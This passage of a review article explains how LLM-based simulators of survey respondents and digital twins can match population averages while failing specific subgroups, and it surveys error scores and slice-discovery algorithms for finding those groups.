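# Automated discovery of the groups for which simulators of human judgment fail

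## How models simulate human judgment, and how an average score can hide a failing group

A simulator of human judgment is a model that predicts what a person or group would answer, choose or prefer. Pollsters, market researchers and AI developers use simulators because asking real people is slow and expensive. Most simulators today are large language models, whose training text contains enough about how different people talk and vote for the models to guess fairly well what many of them would say. A simulator can match a population closely overall and still be badly wrong about some group within it. Automated discovery of failing groups means using an algorithm to search for such groups, based on the human answers and the simulator's errors.

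### What stands in for people

The most common design is the simulated respondent, a language model that is given a description of someone and answers a survey as that person. In *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, Morris (2025) created simulated respondents for Verasight, an American survey firm, by turning the records of 1,500 adults who had answered a real poll into short descriptions. One description might be of a 61-year-old white woman in Florida with a bachelor's degree, an income of $50,000 to $75,000 and moderate, independent politics. The model then received a poll question, such as whether she approves of Donald Trump's handling of the presidency, with the answer options, and had to pick the one she would most likely choose.

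A digital twin simulates one real person using their earlier answers or an interview with them, instead of a handful of traits. Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans and put each transcript into the prompt of a separate simulator, as Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*. Some firms use the term more loosely, for simulated respondents built from census records rather than anyone's actual opinions.

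AI developers also use simulators to rate the output of AI systems. A reward model learns to do this from human comparisons. For instance, raters pick the better of two summaries of the same article, and after training on many such picks, the model gives any new summary a score that should track what the raters would have preferred. A language-model judge doesn't need that training, because the developer shows a general-purpose model both summaries and asks which is better. Developers often train other models on these scores, so a mistake about one group of raters can spread to those models.

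Surveys offer the clearest view of how simulators fail, because a survey file usually records something about who gave each answer.

### Checking a simulator against answers it has not seen

To validate a simulator, a researcher collects answers from real people, withholds some of them from the simulator, and compares its predictions with the withheld answers. What the test can show depends on which answers are withheld. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, give the example of Centaur, a language model that Binz and colleagues fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Binz and colleagues tested it on participants excluded from its training data and, in a separate and much harder test, on entire experiments excluded from that data.

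A language model's training text may contain the published results of old surveys, so the model can repeat an answer without predicting anything. Testing on new questions or elections avoids this problem. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* tested synthetic samples on 14 races. The samples missed the two-party margin by 8.3 points, against 6.4 for polling averages from the same day (both are root-mean-square errors, which count large misses more heavily). People also change their own answers from one week to the next, so a simulator can't be expected to match them perfectly. Park and colleagues scored each twin relative to how well the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. On the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, the twins were 85% as accurate as the people themselves.

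Pollsters look first at the topline, the percentage of the whole sample that gives each answer, and then at the crosstabs, the same percentages within groups such as women or the over-65s. Each simulated person's answer can also be compared with the real person's. Accuracy at one of these levels does not ensure accuracy at the others. In Morris's poll, 39% of the simulated respondents and 42% of the real ones approved of Trump, yet the simulation counted roughly a fifth of the people who really disapproved of him as supporters. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) found a similar gap in a larger sample, 14,000 simulated respondents matched to real people in the European Social Survey. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of their two models, the simulated answers correlated 0.59 with the estimated typical answer for a person of that profile, but only 0.28 with the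 actual person's answer. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) also reports that models reproduce the spread of a group's answers much more easily than they predict individuals' answers.

### How an average hides a group

Suppose a simulator gets 10% of answers wrong for nine-tenths of a population and 40% wrong for the remaining tenth. Its average error is

$$0.9 \times 0.10 + 0.1 \times 0.40 = 0.13$$

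A simulator that errs 13% of the time for everybody gets the same score, so the average can't be used to tell the two apart. Failures in smaller groups are even harder to detect. If the badly predicted people made up 1% of the population, the average would be 0.103, which most readers would round to 0.10. The average can even improve while predictions for the group get worse. If a new version cuts the majority's error to 0.08 and raises the minority's to 0.50, the average falls to 0.122, and a developer who watches only that figure will prefer the new version. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) lists among known failures corrections that improved an aggregate target but made results worse for demographic subgroups.

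Toplines have a further problem, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If a simulator puts support for a policy 10 points too high among Democrats and 10 points too low among an equal number of Republicans, the combined figure comes out exactly right. Write $w_g$ for the share of the population in group $g$, and $r_g$ for the simulated percentage minus the real one in that group. Then

$$\left|\sum_g w_g r_g\right| \le \sum_g w_g \left|r_g\right|$$

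The left side is the topline error, and the right side is the average size of the group errors. They are equal only when no two groups err in opposite directions. This gives readers of a published comparison a rough test for cancelling errors. If the groups cover the whole population and every group's error is larger than the topline error, some errors must have cancelled, because an average cannot be smaller than every number in it.

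### Good totals and bad subgroups

Verasight has published a series of comparisons between its human respondents and simulated copies of them. In the first, the best of the OpenAI models that Morris tried came within about 4 points of the real overall result on Trump approval. Among Black respondents, however, it put disapproval at 85% when the real figure was 70%. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, later reported that subgroup errors in that first study averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest subgroups. Verasight's *Synthetic Sampling Report II* puts the average at more than 10, while the first report gives 8 points for its race and age groups. The averages presumably differ because they include different groups, but Verasight does not explain the difference. The 30-point errors should be read with some caution, because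 the human percentage in a very small subgroup is based on few people. The 4-point error applies only to familiar questions. On 52 single-answer questions, many of them from outside researchers and far from politics, Morris and Leff measured an average error of 14.5 points across the whole sample.

In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns (2026) then tried to build the strongest simulator they could. They drew 1,000 people from census microdata, added facts about each person's local area, used statistical models to fill in likely political attitudes, and asked GPT-5.4 how likely each person was to give each answer to 16 questions. The topline error fell to 6.6 points, but the error was 10.4 points for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats. The topline error was smaller than all three because the simulator pulled both parties toward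 an even split, placing Republicans too far left and Democrats too far right, and these opposite errors partly cancelled. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 lowered the topline error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so too small a synthetic sample cannot explain the error.

Verasight sells surveys of human panels and could lose business if synthetic samples worked well, which is a reason to look for other evidence too. Its evidence is still worth considering, because the firm publishes its prompts and reports successes as well as failures. For example, it reports that the latest of these simulators estimated Trump's approval with an error of 2.1 points, about what a repeat poll of 1,000 people would give.

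Pew Research Center also runs a human panel, the American Trends Panel, but as a non-profit research body. As Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes, its researchers built one AI double for each panel member in the comparison and put the same survey to both. The results for Trump's approval in January 2026 appear in Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026):

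| Approve of Trump, January 2026 | Real (%) | Synthetic (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 37 | 46 | 9 |
| Democrats and leaners | 6 | 7 | 1 |
| Republicans and leaners | 72 | 88 | 16 |

Here the two parties' errors do not cancel. The 9-point error in the total comes mostly from a 16-point error among Republicans, averaged with a near-zero error among Democrats. By April the error among Republicans had grown to 19 points, because real Republicans had become even less favorable to Trump and the synthetic ones had not. *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists Republicans and Black adults among the groups with especially large errors across the whole project. Verasight's simulator made Republicans too moderate, while Pew's made them too loyal. Different simulators, on different questions, can fail on the same group in opposite directions,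 so knowing that a group is hard to simulate does not tell an analyst how to correct the error.

Whether a simulator appears to fail a group can also depend on the score used. *Beyond the Mean*, a 2026 paper on training survey simulators from small pilot samples, reports several scores for each subgroup of its 1,392 respondents. On one measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect, the whole sample scores 0.85 and the 215 conservatives score 0.40. Mean absolute error is 0.61 for both. An auditor who saw only the error would have overlooked the conservatives. The agreement score is imprecise for a group that small, though, with a 95% interval from 0.00 to 0.65.

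A high average hid a failing group even in the study that introduced the method. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2023) built a "silicon sample" to match a human one. They took participants in the American National Election Studies, a large academic survey, wrote a first-person backstory for each from up to ten recorded traits, and had GPT-3 complete a sentence about how that person voted. They compared its choices with the reported votes using the tetrachoric correlation, a measure for pairs of two-valued variables. Across the whole sample, the correlation was 0.90 in 2012, 0.92 in 2016 and 0.94 in 2020. For pure independents, who lean to neither party, it was 0.31, 0.41 and 0.02. In 2020, when the overall correlation was highest, GPT-3 picked the independents' candidate only 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

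This evidence is useful partly because Argyle and colleagues were arguing in favour of silicon samples. They reported the exception and suggested that anyone would struggle to predict such voters, whom political scientists had already found to be the most conflicted about the two parties and the least interested in politics. They may well be right. If so, part of the low score reflects the voters' unpredictability rather than a flaw in GPT-3, and a correlation alone cannot show how much each contributes.

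### The table of errors by group, and what it misses

The usual remedy, which most of these researchers applied, is a table that gives the error separately by age, sex, race, party and so on. Such a table takes little work to make and is easy to read. Argyle and colleagues listed 22 subgroups in theirs, and the independents stand out at once.

These groups stand out because whoever made the table thought to include a row for them. If the same 2020 results had rows only for sex, age and church attendance, the lowest correlation would be 0.90, for people aged 18 to 30, and a reader would conclude that GPT-3 works for everyone. Each row is also an average, so the row for women will hide a failure among a tenth of women, just as the total hides a failure among a tenth of the population. The simulation can therefore fail for people with a particular combination of traits even when the row for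 each trait looks fine.

The other gap is that a table can only break down errors by attributes recorded in the data. Census records contain no party affiliation, so Morris and colleagues had to fill it in with a statistical model, and party turned out to be the attribute with the largest errors. An auditor with only the census columns would have seen errors mostly in the high single digits by race and age, and between 7.6 and 9.6 points by education. Those errors are worse than the topline, but the auditor would still have missed the 13.8-point error among Democrats.

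Surveys often ask about party, but they don't record much of what makes people answer differently. Suchecki and Florès tried to predict real Europeans' answers to 15 attitude questions from the same profile that the simulators received, which included personal values as well as the ordinary demographics. The profile explained about a fifth (0.192) of the variance in the answers. Some of the rest must come from people answering inconsistently, which no grouping could explain. But some may come from shared experiences and convictions that no survey records, and a simulator could be wrong about everyone who shares them without any row of the table showing it. Better simulators do not remove this difficulty. Anthis and colleagues note that the interview-based twins of Park and colleagues had smaller gaps in accuracy between demographic groups, which is encouraging but doesn't show whether the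 gaps also shrank for groups that demographics don't identify.

The open question is whether an analyst can find the failing groups from the human answers and the simulator's errors, without naming the groups in advance. Machine-learning researchers have built algorithms for such searches, called slice discovery methods, though mainly for other kinds of models. A slice is a set of cases that an analyst can describe, or at least predict, and on which the model's error is higher than on the rest.

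## What counts as a simulation failure for one person

A search for slices requires a score for how wrong the simulator was on each person and item. Reasonable scores can give different answers about who is badly simulated, as they did for the conservatives in *Beyond the Mean*, so the choice of score partly determines which groups the search will find.

### Three error scores

The residual is the simulator's answer minus the human one. For person $p$ and item $i$,

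$$r_{pi} = \hat{y}_{pi} - y_{pi}$$

where $\hat{y}_{pi}$ is the simulated answer and $y_{pi}$ the real one. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the simulator says 6, the residual is +1. The absolute error, $|r_{pi}|$, drops the sign. To compare items with different scales, researchers often divide it by the length of the scale and subtract the result from 1, which here gives an accuracy of $1 - 1/6 = 0.833$.

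Another score ignores who gave which answer and compares the spread of answers in a whole group. Let $F(k)$ be the share of the group that answers $k$ or lower on an item with $K$ ordered options. The distribution error is

$$W = \sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \left|F_{\text{sim}}(k) - F_{\text{human}}(k)\right|$$

The Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the average number of scale points by which answers would have to move to turn the simulated distribution into the human one.

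The scores can give opposite verdicts. Take an invented group of four people who answer 2, 2, 6 and 6 on a seven-point item, and three simulators that fail in different ways:

| Simulator | Its answers | Mean residual | Mean absolute error | Distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the middle answer | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives the right answers to the wrong people | 6, 6, 2, 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
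| Puts everyone one point too high | 3, 3, 7, 7 | +1 | 1 | 1 |

The middle-answer simulator is wrong about every person by two points, but the errors cancel, so the mean residual is zero. A search on mean residuals would flag only the last simulator, which has the smallest absolute error of the three. Whether swapping people's answers counts as a failure depends on the use. The percentages a pollster wants are still correct, but a firm that wants to know what a particular customer thinks gets the opposite of that customer's opinion.

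Errors do cancel to this extent in practice. *Mind the Gaps* (Dahiya, 2026) describes a simulator of small merchants from the company Semilattice, which grouped people with similar writing and trained a separate model for each cluster. The signed error averaged only +0.437 scale positions, but within a typical cluster its standard deviation was about 1.85. The 50 worst clusters had much the same mix of ages, incomes and locations as the whole population, so a table of errors by demographic group would probably have missed them.

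Storing the signed residuals makes sense because an analyst can compute absolute errors from them but cannot recover the signs from absolute errors. Distribution error is harder to use in a search because it is defined only for a group, and an algorithm that sorts individual cases needs a value for each case.

### Human inconsistency and excess error

The noise ceiling is the best score any predictor could reach, given that people do not always answer the same question the same way twice. Excess error is how far the simulator falls short of that ceiling. Researchers usually estimate the ceiling by asking the same people the same questions again, as Park and colleagues did for their interview-based twins.

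This adjustment can reverse a ranking. Suppose a simulator predicts 60% of answers correctly in group A, whose members repeat their own answers 65% of the time. In group B it predicts 70% correctly, and members repeat their answers 95% of the time. A search on raw error flags A, because the error is 40% there and 30% in B. Excess error is only 5 points for A but 25 for B, so searching on that flags B instead. Dividing instead of subtracting, as Park and colleagues did, gives 92% for A and 74% for B, which also flags B. People in group B have settled views that the simulator gets wrong, and a better simulator could get them right. The pure independents whose votes GPT-3 could barely predict may be a real example of group A, but finding out would require retesting such voters.

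Questions need the same adjustment. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) finds that, across 68 questions, the model tends to be less accurate on those that people answer inconsistently (a rank correlation of 0.64). A search for badly predicted questions based on raw error would therefore partly return ambiguous ones.

People sometimes change their minds between a survey and its retest, which makes their answers look less reliable than they were. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) therefore treats the human retest figure as a lower bound on reliability. It uses one survey that repeated its items after ten days and another that repeated them after two years. If opinion in one group is changing quickly, its members will look inconsistent, and the simulator's errors about them will look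 more excusable than they are.

### Retest agreement is not a strict ceiling

Even without any change of mind, a simulator can beat the retest figure. Take a woman who says yes to a question on 80% of occasions, each time independently of what she said before. Her answers on two occasions agree if both are yes or both are no, which has probability

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

If a person answers yes to a question 80% of the time, a simulator that always predicts yes is right 80% of the time. That is 12 points above the 68% rate at which she agrees with herself when asked twice. The simulator does better because it always predicts her usual answer, while her first answer is sometimes one of her rare noes.

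More generally, if $p$ is the probability of a person's more common answer to a yes/no question, the best possible prediction scores $p$, and retest agreement is $a = p^2 + (1-p)^2$. The gap between the two is $(2p-1)(1-p)$, which is largest, at 12.5 points, when $p = 0.75$. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1 + \sqrt{2a - 1}}{2}$$

This is the group's true ceiling if all its members are equally inconsistent. If they instead divide into people who never waver and people who answer at random, the true ceiling is $a$ itself, and any other mixture falls in between. For group A the ceiling therefore lies between 65% and 77%, and for group B between 95% and 97%. Excess error is then somewhere from 5 to 17 points for A and from 25 to 27 for B. B is still the worse failure, but A may have a good deal more wrong with it than the simple subtraction suggested. (The algebra assumes that people don't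 remember their first answer. Those who do, and repeat it, will look more consistent than they are.)

Noise limits correlations in a similar way. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) scores models against the average ratings that people in different societies gave to everyday behavior. About a fifth of the variation between societies in those averages is noise from who happened to take the survey. A model's correlation with the ratings therefore has a ceiling equal to the square root of their reliability. That ceiling is 0.90 on average, higher than the correlation of roughly 0.8 expected between two such surveys.

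Researchers who train models on human labels had met the problem before. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) was that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. Richie, Grover and Tsui later ran simulations on the question, and they state in the title of their 2022 paper that inter-annotator agreement "is not the ceiling" (cited in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, 2026). Retest agreement is still useful for spotting a group like A, but a score near 100% of it doesn't prove that the simulator can't improve.

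### Sampling noise in small groups

When an analyst compares percentages for a group, individual wavering mostly averages out, and chance differences in who took the survey matter more. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts groups of 15 and 350 respondents in the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire. Suppose half of a large population agrees with a statement and a perfect simulator predicts 50%. A random sample of 15 people will differ from that prediction by about 10 points on average, and a sample of 350 by about 2. Absolute and distribution errors can't go below zero, so chance differences in either direction add to them. A search that ranks groups by these errors will therefore put small groups near the top even if the simulator is perfect.

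*Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* bootstraps each group's error by redrawing the human respondents with replacement many times and recalculating the error each time. It then ranks groups by the lower end of the resulting 95% interval instead of by the estimate itself. This prevents many false alarms, but small groups have wide intervals, so some that are badly simulated will drop off the list.

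Another approach is to measure how far apart two sets of human answers are and use that distance as a floor for the simulator's error. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025), two halves of the same human sample differed by a distribution error of 0.05 on one psychological scale and 0.03 on another. Simulated samples differed from the humans by 0.19 and 0.07 on average, but the error varied with the settings. On the second scale, the best settings came as close to the humans as the human halves did to each other. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), resampling the human answers alone produced an error of about 0.1, half that of a guess that spreads answers evenly over the scale. The floor depends on a group's size and on how much its members disagree, so each group needs its own. *Language Model Fine-Tuning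 on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports a floor for every group beside the model's error.

### Comparison with the survey average

A simulator can score well without using any information about the people it simulates, because many answers are fairly close to the average. The natural check is to compare it with a baseline that predicts the survey average for everyone.

da Silva, Lukk and colleagues (2026), in *Population Fidelity*, ran this check on World Values Survey answers from five countries about happiness, left-right politics, religious attendance and trust in other people. They divided respondents by country, survey year, sex, age, education, employment and marital status into as many as 687 cells of at least 20 people, and asked each model to answer as the people in every cell. The baseline gave every cell the same distribution of answers, the average over all cells. It matched or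 beat the model's accuracy in 157 of 164 combinations of model, question and way of obtaining the answer. They also computed a score that is equivalent to

$$1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{baseline}}}$$

where $E$ is the average distribution error over cells. A model no better than the baseline gets zero, and the median was −0.56, meaning an error 56% larger than the baseline's.

The median model scored 0.832 out of 1, while a baseline that ignores every difference between people scores between 0.848 and 0.915. A high accuracy is therefore little evidence that a model captures those differences. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because the baseline uses human answers to the same question, which the models never saw. The baseline couldn't replace a survey, since it needs those answers first.

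da Silva and colleagues therefore also tested whether the groups that resemble each other in the survey resemble each other in the simulation. The median rank correlation was 0.06, so the models had almost no idea which groups were alike. One newer model did better. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra tied for the highest overall fidelity score on religious attendance, although its accuracy did not beat the baseline on any of the four questions.

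A simulator that stays close to the average will make its largest errors on people who are far from it. In an earlier study of the same survey, Boelaert and colleagues found that a cell's distance from the model's average answer explained up to 95% of the variation in error. A search on raw error would therefore mostly return people with unusual views, and would return much the same people for any simulator that stays close to the average. Subtracting the baseline's error from the simulator's for each person would instead identify people for whom the simulator does worse than if it had ignored who they are. Searching on this difference is an adaptation of these baselines. The difference is also distinct from excess error, which measures how much better any simulator could do.

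### Twins that are 88% accurate and barely tell people apart

The most thoroughly examined digital twins come from the dataset described in *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia et al., 2025). More than 2,000 Americans answered over 500 questions in four waves, the last of which repeated some earlier questions. On the accuracy measure defined above, which gives partial credit for near misses, people's repeated answers scored 81.72% against their earlier ones. The twins scored about 72%, or 88% of the human figure.

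Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to 19 new studies and gave the twins the same questions. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, hardly different from 0.746 for twins given only demographic facts or 0.734 for a model given no information about the person. Random answers scored 0.629. For each of the 164 outcomes, they also correlated the twins' answers with the real ones across people. The average correlation was 0.197, compared with 0.145 for the demographic twins.

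These results are compatible because accuracy measures how close the simulated answers are to the real ones, while correlation measures how well they preserve the order of people. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate themselves 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins that both answer 3 are off by one point each, and so are twins that answer 3 and 5, but only the second pair shows which person is higher. A simulator that cannot tell its subjects apart could therefore still score the 88% that sounds like near-success.

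*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) confirmed this by scoring the other participants' average answer as a prediction. On the original Twin-2K-500 questions, the average reached 75.56% accuracy, compared with 72.65% for the twins. The average also beat the simulators in the three other datasets tested, including the GPT-3 sample of Argyle and colleagues.

They then asked whether the twins' misses were just human inconsistency. Ahn and colleagues subtracted the item's average from each person's answer, which leaves the person's deviation from everyone else, and used the repeated questions to divide the variance of those deviations:

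| Part of the deviation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| A stable tendency to answer higher or lower on everything | 6.4% |
| A stable reaction to the particular question | 54.8% |
| Noise that changes between occasions | 38.8% |

No predictor could explain more than the 61.2% of the variance that is stable, and the twins explained 5.28%. They recovered about a third of people's general tendencies but only a tenth of their reactions to particular questions. People's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those reactions.

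Most of what the twins miss is stable, which is encouraging for anyone searching for failing groups, because stable errors may follow a pattern. A simple regression that used the same personal records, but could also learn from other participants' answers to the question, explained 15.35% of the variance, which is some evidence that part of the pattern can be found. The failure also varies across topics. The reactions that the twins recovered amounted to 13.4% of the variance in deviations on ten questions about support for policies, but only 0.4% on 29 questions outside that task.

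Other twins have done better at telling people apart. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) built twins from a long-running German household panel and reached a correlation of 0.590 on 183 withheld questions. Those questions came from the same panel as the answers in the prompt. Peng and colleagues tested their twins on new studies, which is probably harder.

To see which participants had the better twins, Peng and colleagues also trained a model to predict each person's twin accuracy from 14 demographic questions, then varied one trait at a time. Predicted accuracy was higher for people with more education and income, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. Because the accuracy is raw, these results don't establish which groups the twins fail. People with less education may have answered less consistently, which would make them resemble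 group A, and moderates may be closer to the average that the twins default to. Researchers could check consistency on the older questions with the retests in Twin-2K-500, but not on the items in the new studies, which participants answered only once.

### Right answers, wrong combinations

All the scores so far are averages over items scored separately. A simulated sample can pass on every item and still contain people with the wrong combinations of answers. It might have the right number of weekly churchgoers and of supporters of legal abortion, but nobody who is both.

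Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this with 100 questions from each of two American surveys. For each real respondent, they measured how far that person's full set of answers was from the closest simulated respondent's and from the closest other human's. They divided the 95th percentile of the first distance by the 95th percentile of the second, so the ratio describes people who are hard to match. A ratio of 1 means that the simulated sample covers real people as well as another human sample would. The six language models scored between 1.20 and 1.37. A baseline that drew each answer independently from the human percentages, so that a person's answers were unrelated, scored 1.16 on one survey and 1.25 on the other, better than every model in the main test.

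Kumagae and Kaneko then adjusted the models' answers until the percentages matched the human ones on every question. The ratios fell to between 1.13 and 1.23, still above the 1.04 and 1.09 of a statistical model that also reproduces which pairs of answers tend to occur together. Their baselines had an advantage because they learned from the same respondents they were tested on. A few models matched the independent baseline when they reasoned for longer or saw all of a simulated person's earlier answers, but none did as well as the statistical model of pairs.

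The distance from a real person to the nearest simulated one is an error score for that person, though Kumagae and Kaneko use it to grade whole samples, not to search for groups where the simulator fails. Such a search could find people whose individual opinions are all common but whose combination of opinions is missing from the simulation. The combination may be missing because the simulator ties opinions too closely to traits or because the sample contains the wrong mix of people, and an analyst can't tell which from the distance alone.

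## Searching recorded attributes for groups with high error

A search can check every combination of the attributes a survey records, including groups that nobody thought to put in a table of errors, but it needs an exact definition of what to look for.

### What makes a set of people a slice

A slice starts with a membership rule, a function $g$ that takes the recorded facts about a person and gives 1 for members and 0 for everyone else. Write $S$ for the members, $\bar{S}$ for everyone else, and $E$ for the average error in a set of people. The error in the slice must exceed the error outside it by at least some margin $\delta$, and the slice must contain at least $m$ people:

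$$E(S) - E(\bar{S}) \ge \delta \qquad \text{and} \qquad |S| \ge m$$

The analyst chooses both thresholds and the error score.

These conditions aren't enough, because in most surveys the set of all the people the simulator got wrong would satisfy them. The error is 100% inside this set and zero outside, so no slice can have a larger gap, and the set is easily big enough. But this trivial slice is useless to the analyst, who would need a new person's real answer to decide whether that person belongs to it, and with the real answer wouldn't need the simulator.

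A group must also be coherent, meaning that its members have something in common besides being predicted badly. When the search uses recorded attributes, the rule defining a group must therefore be short and use only facts available before the person answers the question. A survey with fifty attributes may contain exactly one widowed 47-year-old dentist who rents in Ohio, so a long enough rule could pick out every mistake individually by listing descriptions like this. A rule that uses the answer to the question being tested can also select people because they were predicted badly. If a simulator answers yes for everybody, "people who said no" have an error of 100%.

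### An invented survey

Suppose 800 people say whether shops should open on Sundays. The survey records whether each person is under 45, goes to church weekly, and lives in a city or in the country. The simulator treats the young as secular and the old as devout, and does badly with people who don't fit:

| Group | People | Wrongly simulated as yes | Wrongly simulated as no | Error | Mean residual |
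|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 45, churchgoer | 200 | 80 | 0 | 40% | +0.40 |
| Under 45, not a churchgoer | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 45 or over, churchgoer | 200 | 10 | 10 | 10% | 0 |
| 45 or over, not a churchgoer | 200 | 40 | 40 | 40% | 0 |

(The residual counts yes as 1 and no as 0. Half of each group lives in a city, and the errors are the same in both places.)

The overall error is 25%, and the usual table of errors by trait would also show 25% for under-45s, over-45s, churchgoers, non-churchgoers, city people and country people.

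### Lattice search

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced Slice Finder, a tool for finding where a classifier performs badly, and most work on this problem stems from it. Its slices are combinations of attribute values, such as "under 45 and churchgoer". They form a lattice, in which each slice is linked to the narrower slices that add one more condition. The search starts with single conditions and works down one level at a time.

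It scores each slice by an effect size, which divides the gap in error by the spread of the individual errors:

$$\phi = \sqrt{2}\;\frac{E(S) - E(\bar{S})}{\sqrt{\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_{\bar{S}}^2}}$$

Here $\sigma_S^2$ and $\sigma_{\bar{S}}^2$ are the variances of the errors inside and outside the slice. An effect size of 1 means the mean errors inside and outside the slice are about one standard deviation apart. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Chung and colleagues used a threshold of 0.4 in their main comparisons.

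On the invented survey, the search first scores the six slices with one condition. All have the same error as the people outside them, so their effect size is zero and none passes. Adding a second condition gives twelve pairs. Young churchgoers have an error of 40%, against 20% for everyone else, and therefore

$$\phi = \sqrt{2} \times \frac{0.20}{\sqrt{0.24 + 0.16}} \approx 0.45$$

This exceeds the threshold. Older non-churchgoers get the same score, and the other ten pairs fail. Slice Finder also tests whether each candidate's gap is statistically significant, correcting for the number of tests. Both groups pass easily, at least before the correction ($t \approx 5.2$). The search then checks the four combinations of three conditions that lie outside these two groups, finds nothing and stops.

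Slice Finder never subdivides a slice that has already passed, because a narrower version would cover fewer people and take longer to describe. As a result, a larger error can lead to a less specific report. If the simulator were wrong about 80% of young churchgoers instead of 40%, the under-45s and the churchgoers would each have an error of 45%, against 25% for everyone else. Both would pass, with an effect size of 0.43, and the search would report those two broad groups but not young churchgoers, the group responsible. Raising the threshold to 0.5 solves the problem in this example, and Slice Finder has a slider for adjusting it.

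The search finds groups an analyst would be unlikely to list. For a classifier that predicts whether people earn over $50,000, it returned married people, who made up nearly half the data, but also 94 people with a recorded capital gain of exactly 3,103.

### Searching everything without scoring everything

Slice Finder stops once it has found as many slices as the user asked for, and these need not be the worst ones. The alternative is to search every combination up to some length, skipping those that can't contain anything better than what has already been found. *SubROC* (Siegl, Coşkun and colleagues, 2025) does this with an upper bound on the score that any narrower version of a group could reach.

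A simple bound on the error rate illustrates the idea. Suppose slices must contain at least 100 people. The young non-churchgoers include 20 mistakes, so even if all 20 fell in one subgroup of 100, its error rate would be 20%. The search has already found groups with 40% error, so it can skip every subdivision of this one. Siegl and colleagues derived similar bounds for three more complicated scores. In the best case for one of these scores, on census data with about 200,000 records and 41 attributes, the bounds cut the run time from about 20 hours to 12 minutes. With other settings for the same score and data, the results ranged from no speedup to a search about six times as fast.

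That score is the area under the ROC curve (ROC AUC). For a simulator that gives each person a probability of saying yes, it is the chance that a random person who said yes gets a higher probability than a random person who said no. It depends only on how the simulator ranks people within the group. If the simulator's probabilities were ten points too high for everyone in a group, the ranking would not change and the score would not reveal the error.

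Searching for the worst score also favors tiny groups. On another census dataset, the five worst groups by ROC AUC averaged 27 people, barely over the minimum of 20, and none of the five passed a test on separate data. Multiplying each score by the group's size raised to a power $\alpha$ counteracts this. With $\alpha = 1$ and some other adjustments, 77 of the top 100 groups passed. But the top five now averaged 6,492 people, more than half of those searched, and finding a group that large does little to narrow down where the model fails. Choosing $\alpha$ means judging how small a failing group can be and still matter.

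Siegl and colleagues also planted a failure by reversing the classifier's predictions for a group of 54 people. The full search found this group when it used ROC AUC, but with either of the other scores, none of the top ten groups overlapped it by more than a tenth.

### A decision tree fitted to the mistakes

A decision tree sorts cases by a series of questions, each chosen to best separate the outcomes at that step. To find groups with high error, the analyst fits a tree with "simulator right" and "simulator wrong" as the outcomes, then looks for branches where the simulator is often wrong. For graded answers, a regression tree can predict the size of the error instead.

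A tree handles the invented survey poorly because the error is 25% on both sides of every possible first split. In real data, chance would make one split look slightly better than the others. If that split was on age or churchgoing, the next one would isolate both failing groups. If it was on city or country, the tree would need two more splits and would report each failing group as two halves of 100, each with a condition about place that is unrelated to the failure.

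*FreaAI* (Ackerman, Raz and Zalmanovici, 2021) reduces this problem by fitting a separate small tree to every set of one, two or three attributes. The tree fitted to only age and churchgoing finds both groups whole. Three attributes need seven trees and forty need 10,700, which is still manageable because each tree is small. Fitting a tree also sets the cut points for numeric attributes, whereas Slice Finder needs ages sorted into bands beforehand. On an income classifier with an accuracy of 85%, FreaAI found that accuracy was about 80% for people aged 33 to 64. Sorting ages by decade would have split this group into pieces.

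Separate trees also help find groups that overlap. The branches of a single tree never overlap. If a simulator has high error for both churchgoers and rural people, and the tree splits on churchgoing first, rural people appear only as "rural people who are not churchgoers". Lattice search can report both groups in full.

### An auditor trained on the residual

Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, approach the problem as one of prediction. If a model can predict a simulator's residuals from what is known about people, the simulator is making errors that someone could have foreseen. Their condition for a predictor without such errors is

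$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x) - y(x))\big] \le \alpha \quad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

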